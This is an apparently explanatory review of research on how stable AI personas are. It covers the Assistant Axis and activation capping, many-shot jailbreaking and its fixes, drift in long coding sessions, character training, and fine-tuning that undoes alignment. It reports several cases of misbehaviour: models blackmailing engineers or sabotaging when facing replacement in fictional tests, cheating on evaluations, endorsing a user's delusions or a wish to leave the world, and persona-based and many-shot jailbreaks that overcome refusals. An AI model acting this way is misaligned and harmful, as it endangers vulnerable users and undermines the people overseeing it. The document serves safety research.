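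The role a model played also affected how often it gave harmful answers, apart from its distance from the Assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant persona therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain. The experiment used role prompts to move models away from the Assistant, so the correlation between distance and harmful answers may be different when an ordinary conversation moves them.

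In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen over many turns about a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first, but later called the user a pioneer and said they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama became a distressed user's only companion and then endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. The model's position on the axis fell in both cases. The researchers designed these conversations to look for failures, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen.

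A model's position on the axis is also a poor measure of its values. Poets and fools were among the characters least like the Assistant, and a request for rougher, more ironic prose moved a model away from it. A shift could therefore reflect a change in the model's style while its views stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked for this problem in a related set of persona directions and found that about 82% of that set lay outside the directions for style. Style therefore probably doesn't explain everything such measurements pick up, but the test didn't use the same axis. Lu and colleagues didn't check whether models near the far end of the axis give different answers on, say, immigration or honesty.

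### Activation capping

If moving away from the Assistant can lead to harm, one remedy is to limit how far a model can go. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. While the model is writing, it changes the activations h at a layer according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to exactly τ.

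The toy axis (1, 0) shows how this works with τ = 7:

| Activations before | Position | min(position − 7, 0) | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | 8 | 0 | (8, 3) |
| (5, 9) | 5 | −2 | (7, 9) |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −5 | (7, 4) |

The second coordinate stays the same, so the model keeps whatever information it holds outside the axis. Constant steering would also shift the first answer, even though it was already in the normal range.

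Capping worked best on eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ near the average position of the model's default answers. Capping only one layer wasn't enough. The multi-layer caps cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of math, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers didn't report capping results for Gemma.

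Even from the lowest attack success rate in the study, 65.3%, a 60% cut would still leave about 26% of attacks succeeding. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the method may do slightly worse on new attacks. In the case studies, capping stopped Qwen from encouraging the user's delusions and led Llama to recognise the signs of a crisis. But the researchers replayed the original user messages, so they couldn't see how the user would have responded to the better answers.

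An English threshold also doesn't work as intended in other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default state in 30 of them, and it was below the English threshold in every one. A cap meant to leave normal answers alone would therefore change them in all 30. The direction of the axis also varies by language. Its cosine similarity with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, although two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 with each other.

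### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". The persona attacks and the emotional conversations show that these three models can leave that region easily, but not that too little post-training is the reason. Each model had a single, finished post-training process, and the three also differ in size, developer and pretraining data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of post-training. Comparing them with the base models doesn't help either, because the base models had no default Assistant to move away from.

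A proper test would run the same attacks and conversations on saved copies of a model from each stage of post-training, which are available for Olmo 3. The closest existing study is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026). They looked for directions in Olmo 3 7B that correspond to evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, and could still bring out the same traits in the fully post-trained model. This supports the idea that post-training works with characters the model already has.

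They then steered the SFT, DPO and final versions with the same directions. SFT reduced the effect of steering only for rudeness. DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added little further reduction. If a smaller effect means a firmer persona, the kind of training mattered more than the amount.

That reading has a problem. The researchers measured the effect as the trait score with steering minus the score without it, and a model that is already more sycophantic has less room to become more so. Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic at the DPO stage, so part of the smaller effect could come from its higher starting score. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, also found that safety-related values in the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 7B rose during SFT, then lost part of that gain during DPO.

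Languages provide a natural comparison within one model, since Qwen was presumably trained on far more English than Swahili. Yoo and colleagues found that the rarer a language is on the web, the further Qwen's default state in that language tends to be from the English Assistant (a rank correlation of 0.83), as expected if less training left the persona weaker. But a language that is rare on the web is probably rare in both pretraining and post-training, and Alibaba hasn't published the amounts. The comparison also measures every language against an English axis, so part of the distance may reflect a different representation of the Assistant in Swahili rather than a weaker one.

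## Long conversations and long agent sessions

In conversations of fifteen turns, the latest message seemed to matter most. Over hundreds of turns, or thousands of steps of agent work, the rest of the context may matter more. This is because a language model can pick up a behaviour from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model that has just read twenty English words with their French translations will translate the twenty-first. Similarly, a long run of examples can bring back behaviour that post-training suppressed.

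### How examples add up

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured how quickly this happens. They filled the context with examples of an assistant behaving badly, then recorded the surprise of one more bad answer, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. The average surprise followed a simple curve:

surprise = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the surprise when there are few of them, the exponent α sets how fast the surprise falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. Harmless tasks gave curves of the same shape, so the bad examples probably work through the model's ordinary ability to learn from context. That makes the problem hard to fix without damaging that useful ability.

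The researchers then tracked the curve during ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning aimed at helpful, harmless and honest answers. Both raised C, so a bad answer became less likely after one or two examples. But K hardly changed and neither method lowered α, so further examples wore down the resistance at the same rate as before.

To see what this means, set K to zero and ask how many examples bring the surprise down to some level s:

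n = (C/s)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.5 and s is 1, which corresponds to a probability of a bad answer of about 37%. With C = 10, the model reaches that probability after 100 examples. Doubling C to 20 raises the number of examples to only 400. But with a single example in the context, the same doubling cuts the probability of a bad answer from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 485 million. A test with short prompts would therefore show an enormous improvement, even though the model would still reach 37% with four times as many examples.

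| α | Examples needed, C = 10 | Examples needed, C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

These values are illustrative, and the pessimistic conclusion depends on α. If α is already small, raising C may be enough, because no context window (the most text a model can take in at once) holds ten billion examples. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher C might suffice for models with limited context. But combining the examples with other jailbreaks could lower C again, and within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α.

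### Training on long contexts

An obvious remedy is to train on the attack itself. Anil and colleagues tried SFT on good answers to prompts containing up to ten bad examples, then tested the model on prompts with up to 30. C rose again and α barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result, even when they made up half of the training mix.

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the curve. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some contained 8 to 65 bad answers followed by a good one. Others were ordinary conversations, or number sequences for the model to continue, included to preserve its ability to learn from context.

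The table gives the slope of the curve on logarithmic scales when the model's host also removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A negative slope means more examples make the bad answer more likely, and a slope of zero means they make no difference.

| Test set | Slope before fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | −0.022 | −0.013 |
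| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults, same source as the training data | −0.013 | +0.005 |

The original model was highly vulnerable to the longest attacks when the markers were left in. Fine-tuning almost eliminated these failures, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different context lengths relative to their training, though they also used different models. Anil and colleagues tested contexts three times as long as those in their targeted training, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested up to 48 examples, which was within the range they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery showed that their result generalised to new sources of harmful requests, but not to longer contexts. On the first test set the slope stayed negative, and they project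 that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window in their experiments but well within the windows of many current models.

Even so, training on 4,000 examples did something that general alignment training had not done in the Claude models. Like recovery training for bad openings, it covered a situation that earlier training had missed.

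### What fine-tuning changes, on a Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the stubborn exponent. They treat a model as uncertain about which behaviour the context calls for, and each example as evidence. In the simplest case, with two candidate behaviours,

odds of the unwanted behaviour after n examples = prior odds × (p/q)^n

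where p is the probability of an example under the unwanted behaviour and q its probability under the trained one. The persona selection account used the same rule for training examples, but here the evidence is in the prompt. The full version also has a term for how informative each example is.

Suppose each example is twice as likely under the unwanted behaviour as under the wanted one. If the unwanted behaviour has a prior probability of 1%, seven examples are enough to make it the more likely of the two. If post-training cuts that prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, it takes fourteen examples, only seven more.

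The Bayesian account is even less encouraging than the power law. Lowering the initial probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the initial surprise, which doubles the number of examples needed on the Bayesian account but quadruples it under a power law with α = 0.5. Arora and colleagues found that both formulas fitted real models about equally well, so we can't tell from their data which is right. They don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

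Their formula separates a model's prior for a behaviour, or how likely the behaviour is at the start, from its knowledge of how to carry the behaviour out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version had lower priors than the base version for answering harmful requests and for unwanted answers on three personality tests. But instruction tuning hadn't made the unwanted behaviour harder to learn from context, and after enough examples both versions settled on it.

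They also varied the amount of post-training, though only in toy models. They pretrained small networks on artificial data from five sources, then applied SFT with data from just one of them. A small amount of SFT shifted the prior towards that source and left the model's knowledge of the other four mostly intact. With much more SFT, using up to as much data as pretraining, that knowledge faded too. Larger models needed more SFT before their priors shifted. DPO damaged the model's knowledge of all five sources, including the one it was meant to favour.

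On this account, the amount of post-training can matter, but perhaps only at a scale close to that of pretraining. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may be too small. Ackerman and Panickssery later fine-tuned the same Llama model and did not need that scale. This may be because their fine-tuning taught the model a new pattern, in which a good answer follows a long run of bad ones, so it did not have to erase the old behaviour.

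### Real coding sessions

Few users fill a context with hundreds of bad examples, but an agent that writes software for hours routinely produces a long context, much of it the agent's own output. *ContextEcho* tests whether such sessions change how a model presents itself. Its 57 sessions, which range from 28 to 2,484 user messages, come from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for real work, mostly software engineering.

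The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a question unrelated to the work, and then discarded the copy so that no question could affect a later one. They used 25 questions, such as "Who are you?", "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the cautious manner of an AI assistant. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that just named Python and praised it scored 0. The model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and layout as the session. The drift gap is the rating after filler minus the rating after the real session.

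The researchers compared 23 models from ten organisations using one Claude Code session with 1,242 user messages and 9,643 agent steps. On the five questions closest to coding, 17 of the models had a gap of at least 0.3. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and its Opus 4.1 a gap of −0.05, so the company that made a model was a poor predictor of its gap. Every model read a transcript that Claude had written, so for most of them the test measured the effect of another model's voice.

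A closer look at four Anthropic models shows how early the gap can appear:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the later rises are uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was already present at the first measurement and fell slightly afterwards. The main tests gave models a window of about 30,000 characters, however long the session had run. A repeat with the full context also found no growth, so the limited window probably doesn't explain the flat trend.

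A shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, had about the same effect as the real one. The gap therefore seems to depend on the presence of real work in the context rather than the history of a particular session. This may also explain why compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary to save space, did not reset the gap. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. If any real work can cause the gap, a summary of that work followed by more of it would too.

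The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. For Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 on the three-point scale across the whole collection, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on whether the gap was positive. In every judge's scores, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

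### Is stating a preference a failure?

A model that names a favourite programming language no longer behaves like one kind of assistant, but it is hard to see which value it has given up. None of the 25 questions asks about harm, politics or what to do when honesty and helpfulness conflict. Answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed, so the models still described themselves as AI. *ContextEcho* claims only to measure register, the observable manner of the answers. When the researchers steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant along the axis from the previous section, the ratings did not recover.

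For one question, the lower-rated answer may even be more accurate. In one test of Sonnet 4.5, "Have you ever debugged a really frustrating problem?" produced the largest gap of the five questions, with an average rating of 3 after filler text and 0 after the debugging session. A model with hours of debugging in its context has some grounds for answering "yes", while one that has just read filler should answer "no".

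Opus 4.1 is another awkward case. It counts as one of the most stable models, but its average rating was only 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session. It had little room to drift because it stated preferences in both conditions. A developer who wants a model to have a character of its own might consider those stated preferences a success.

The same problem affects the proposed cure. The researchers inserted two short exchanges just before the question. One reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and the other showed it how to answer with a bare command. They compared this with placebos that had the same structure but dealt with things like unit conversions:

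| Inserted before the question | Average rating, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo exchanges, three versions | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder exchanges | 2.91 |
| The same instructions, stated twice without a demonstration | 2.99 |

Placebos produced between a quarter and just under half of the improvement, so an interruption helps somewhat even without the reminder's content. The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret because the reminder contains the answers to several of the questions. In Opus 4.1, the reminder raised the average to 2.77, far above that model's rating after filler, so it changed the model's default rather than restoring it.

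Some of the shifts cause practical problems. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6 wrote an answer about 14 times as long late in the session as after filler. Requests for an exact string of characters were unaffected, and newer models often scored near the maximum on tasks with strict format rules. On harder formatting tasks, Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo.

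### Models talking to models

When two models talk without a person involved, each model's output becomes the other's input, and small tendencies can grow with each turn. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than it received.

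*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looks for a milder version of this in debates on 20 controversial topics. An attractor state is a pattern that conversations settle into whatever the subject. Copies of the same model debated for 20 turns, and the researchers compared embeddings of their final messages. The conversations started out alike, then moved towards regions of the embedding space that differed by model. This happened even when neither copy had a side to defend. In a smaller set of repeated runs, the conversations returned to similar regions.

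The study's repeated runs are more convincing than its main separation score. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by one model's own spread, and the researchers treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But that distance already includes both models' spread, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models whose final messages had the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

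When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A long conversation can therefore exaggerate a model's own tendencies or replace them with a partner's, depending on the other models taking part. Embeddings of this kind capture style as well as content, so a model whose embeddings move towards a partner's hasn't necessarily changed its opinion.

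### Assigned characters that fade

Early work on drift examined characters assigned by a prompt. In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of conversation, but the study did not show what a model turns into when that character weakens.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Personas?*, using conversations of more than 100 rounds. They told seven models to play each of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers then cut the conversations off at various points and added questions from standard tests.

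All seven models drifted back towards their usual behaviour. Their answers on a personality test became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no character. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without one had fallen by 41%. The models initially refused fewer unsafe requests in character, but their refusal rate rose towards normal. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, answered one violent question at the start but refused it after 102 rounds. The conversations fitted comfortably within every model's context window, so the description of the character remained in context throughout.

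This is evidence that the trained default is strong. The description stayed in the system prompt throughout, and each reply in character added another example of it. If in-context learning were the only influence, the character should have become firmer. Instead it weakened, and the models moved towards the assistant rather than some third character. No instruction in the conversation described that assistant, so the shift must have come largely from training.

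The users' messages may have contributed to the fading. The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, so these requests seemed to favour the Assistant, as in the fifteen-turn experiments. But the characters also faded in the interviews, where nearly every question was about the character. A reply that slips out of character also becomes an example for the next one, so a small initial pull towards the Assistant could grow.

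Larger models kept their assigned characters better, perhaps because they are better at following the system prompt. They seem unlikely to have weaker defaults, so how much a character fades probably doesn't depend only on the strength of the default. The study also didn't vary post-training, so it can't show whether more of it would make the characters fade faster.

Reminders also work less well for assigned characters than for the default one. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models played students with moderate or severe ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed. A two-sentence reminder of the character reduced the rate of drift by 22–27%, and repeating the full description reduced it by 35–38%. The best method, in which a second model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote specific instructions,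 reduced it by 87%. By contrast, the single reminder in *ContextEcho* kept Sonnet 5's ratings near the maximum for about 100 further messages, although the two studies measure different things.

Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms, and models with no assigned character, because earlier work had found almost no drift in either. The small drift fits the idea of a pull towards the default, since a mild character starts closer to it. The rating scale could also explain it, because a score that starts near the bottom can't fall much.

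## Training a character on purpose

Characters assigned in a system prompt fade over a long conversation, while the default assistant created by post-training tends to come back. Character training tries to make a chosen character equally persistent by training it into the model's weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) produced the first version with public code, data and models. They tested their models after each of two training steps, which gives some evidence on whether more character training makes a character more robust.

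### From ten statements to a trained character

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, three small models that had already been through ordinary post-training. They trained each model separately on 11 personas. Eight are mainly a manner or temperament, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. The other three concern values more directly. "Flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

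The method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes a statement that the model is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then treats the stronger model's answer as the better one in each pair. This step uses about 6 million tokens.
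3. The model from step 2 writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts uses about 8 million tokens.

Unlike most ordinary preference pairs, each pair in step 2 has one answer that is in character and one that isn't, so nearly every pair carries information about the character.

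The transcripts in step 3 can add details that the constitution lacks. A nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model had the constitution in its prompt while it wrote, but the researchers removed the constitution before training.

On the forced-choice test of about 150 traits, the three models initially ranked them quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation rose to 0.87.

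### Telling the model to drop the act

A model that is only playing a part should stop when told to. Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its real identity. They then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 personas each answer came from.

They scored the classifier with

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

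For the sarcastic persona, P is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and R is the share of that model's answers that the classifier labelled sarcastic. If P is 0.9 and R is 0.8, F1 is about 0.85. With 11 personas, guessing at random would score about 0.09.

Personas created only by a system prompt broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. It also needed hand-tuning for each model and sometimes produced incoherent text. Training with both steps gave the highest average score across the three models, ahead of training with the first step alone.

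However, the eight instructions test different things. Some tell the model to stop role-playing, while others just ask for a neutral tone. A model that stays sarcastic when a user asks for a neutral tone has ignored a reasonable request, but this counts as robustness in the test.

A second test avoids the problem because nobody asks the model to change. The original model, without character training, answers the first question. The user then says "Tell me more", and the character-trained model writes the next reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in that reply.

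| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The gain is large in all three models, but one ordinary answer has little influence compared with the hundreds of turns in a long agent session.

### More training or different training?

The second step increased character training from about 6 million tokens to 14 million. But it also used SFT instead of DPO, and writing about the model itself instead of answers to users, so we can't attribute the higher scores to the amount of training alone.

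The second step also included longer conversations. Each example in the first step had one prompt and one answer, while 2,000 of the transcripts in the second step had ten turns. The follow-up test takes place in a second turn, so practice at longer conversations could explain part of the gain. Both speakers stay in character throughout those transcripts, so the models learned to return to their character without seeing examples of it, unlike the models that learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

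A fairer comparison would use the extra 8 million tokens for more of the stronger model's answers, or for ordinary long conversations in character. Maiya and colleagues didn't run either version, and they didn't vary the amount of introspective data. *A list of research directions in character training* includes the relative value of self-reflection and self-conversation among its open questions.

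Some evidence suggests that more DPO, the first step, wouldn't have been enough. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, scored saved copies of the loving Qwen model during both steps. Much of the gain in loving behaviour appeared during DPO, but some copies from partway through that step scored at least as well as the one at its end. The copy from the end of the introspection step scored highest. These results cover one persona in one model, and the scores measure how loving the answers were, not how well the character withstood pressure.

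In another experiment, the amount of training mattered a great deal. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious with money and other resources. Each model answered open-ended questions, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a copy that had a constitution in its prompt. The method stayed the same throughout each run, so the main thing that changed was the number of training tokens.

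The two Gemma models hardly improved until they had trained on more than about 2 million tokens, then improved sharply, while the two Qwen models improved early and levelled off. A test after 1 million tokens would have suggested that the method didn't work on Gemma. The number of tokens mattered more than most details of the constitution's wording, although statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better in all four models than rules for particular situations.

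### The same characters in emails

In 2026, a follow-up to *Open Character Training* tested 10 of the 11 personas in agent tasks. Each model received a long system prompt describing its tools, followed by a task. It then worked through simulated tool results until it sent an email. The follow-up used the original study's classifiers to predict the persona from the body of the email.

| Model and text | F1, range across the three models |
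|---|---|
| Original model, emails | about 0.09 (chance) |
| After the first step, emails | 0.18–0.26 |
| After both steps, emails | 0.29–0.55 |
| After both steps, ordinary chat answers | 0.86–0.94 |

The characters were much harder to recognise in emails than in chat, but each training step still helped. The introspective transcripts contained no agent tasks, so the gain from the second step can't come from practice with tools, though it could come from practice with longer conversations.

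The follow-up didn't replicate the original study's result, though it claims to have done so because its chat scores of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.91 are close to the original 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The original scores come from the harder test, in which the model had to continue after an out-of-character answer, while the follow-up used ordinary first answers. This doesn't affect the drop between chat and email, since both of those figures come from the follow-up.

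The drop may come from the email format rather than from a weaker character. A sarcastic person can write a polite email to a client, and a model may have learned the same convention. The classifiers were also trained on chat answers, so they may miss a character that comes across differently in an email. Asking the same models to write emails in an ordinary chat would help separate the effect of email from the effect of agent work.

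### How much does tone reveal about values?

A classifier that detects sarcasm doesn't measure whether a model has kept its values, so the high scores are good evidence that the model's manner is stable but only indirect evidence that its values are.

*Side Effects of Character Training* comes closer to measuring values. The 11 Qwen personas answered dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, and language models then chose which of two answers better fitted a given constitution. The results are on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of D points means the underlying score is 10^(D/400) times as high.

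On average, training on a constitution raised a model's rating on that constitution by 156 points, to about 2.5 times the original score. For the flourishing persona, which the preprint calls "goodness", the rating rose by only 15 points, to about 1.1 times the original, probably because Qwen's earlier post-training had left little room for improvement. Training on any other persona, even the loving one, lowered the goodness rating.

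Surprisingly, the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Instructing a model to be sarcastic through a system prompt had no such effect. Training the model to be sarcastic may therefore have changed its values, but the judges may also have mistaken its harsh tone for bad intentions.

The preprint also combined training and system prompts for three of the personas (loving, sarcastic and misaligned). Training accounted for 95% of the variation in scores on the loving constitution but only 43% on the misaligned one, with the prompt accounting for the rest. A loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned training, while hostile prompts barely changed the loving model. All these personas came from the same training method, so the difference in how well they held up probably has more to do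 with the character than the amount of training. The loving character was a better fit than the misaligned one for the assistant that Qwen already was.

A model may also reliably state a preference but fail to act on it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution, all with the same five rules. Three of the rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer America and six particular cheeses, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

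By that measure, the training worked. The trained models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. But in a test where an agent can take harmful actions to reach its goal, two of the three trained models took them somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often. The trained models cheated less than the original on single-turn tasks, but about as often on a set of agentic coding tasks. Lying on a test of factual questions fell after SFT, but reinforcement learning that rewarded following the same constitution brought it back close to its original level.

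Cautiousness about money transferred to actions more successfully. Dhoot and colleagues wanted models to value an amount x according to

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

with x in dollars. An agent with these preferences values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should accept a sure $40 instead but turn down a sure $5. The researchers trained on open-ended situations, then tested the models with decisions in several unfamiliar formats, including one that required a tool call.

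On the four formats that tested for excessive risk-taking, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on multiple-choice gambles. In Gemma, though, direct training worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also seems to have learned to avoid risk but not how much to avoid it, because it was too cautious on every question designed to check the exact degree of risk aversion.

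### What laboratories report

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts covering production models or realistic training runs, not just personas. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that the document plays a crucial role in training. An earlier version became public in late 2025, when Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. According to Lambert, Anthropic then confirmed that it had used supervised training to make models follow it.

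The most detailed account is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its alignment data was ordinary chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents and faced replacement, they sometimes blackmailed engineers. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in the safety training.

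Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Agent scenarios like the tests, with acceptable actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with explicit reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
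| More scenarios with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

More data of the same kind helped, but the content of the answers mattered more. The advice chats matched the largest set of agent scenarios with about 1/28 as many tokens. Their quality also mattered, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

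These advice chats contained no tool use, yet they changed how the model acted with tools. Chat training can therefore transfer to agent work, although Claude 4's original chat training hadn't transferred well enough. Format still made some difference. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its harmlessness training, and the model's behaviour in the agent tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools.

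Training a model directly on situations like the tests can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also found signs that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

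Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran the kind of control that *Open Character Training* lacks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

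That model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and benefit tests that were separate from the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. Deceptive tool use became less common, although Jagadeesh and colleagues hadn't specifically trained for good behaviour with tools. In another run, they limited the trait data to conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

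The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. Prompts asking for more helpful health answers still worked about equally well on both models, so the added resistance didn't make the model worse at following useful instructions. Because both models had the same amount of training, the difference between them comes from the content of that training. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger share of trait data would have made the model even more resistant.

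## Later fine-tuning and the loss of earlier training

Many models get further training after their developer finishes post-training. A company may fine-tune a model for customer service, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it on whatever they like. Unlike a long conversation, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can undo the effects of post-training.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that more alignment training doesn't make a model's values more robust to later fine-tuning. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. One part of elasticity is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it. The other is rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly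 aligned model to move back faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

### Two datasets as two springs

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An ideal compression scheme uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 needs three. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the data, which makes the compressed data smaller.

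Ji and colleagues then treat a model as a single compressor for all the data it has trained on. The model has a limited size, so it can't fit everything perfectly, and each dataset counts in proportion to its volume. A good fit to trillions of tokens of web text saves far more bits than a good fit to a small set of example answers. Later fine-tuning adds a little new data and disturbs the balance. Their theorem relates the resulting changes on the two older datasets:

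|D₁| · Δ₁ ∝ |D₂| · Δ₂

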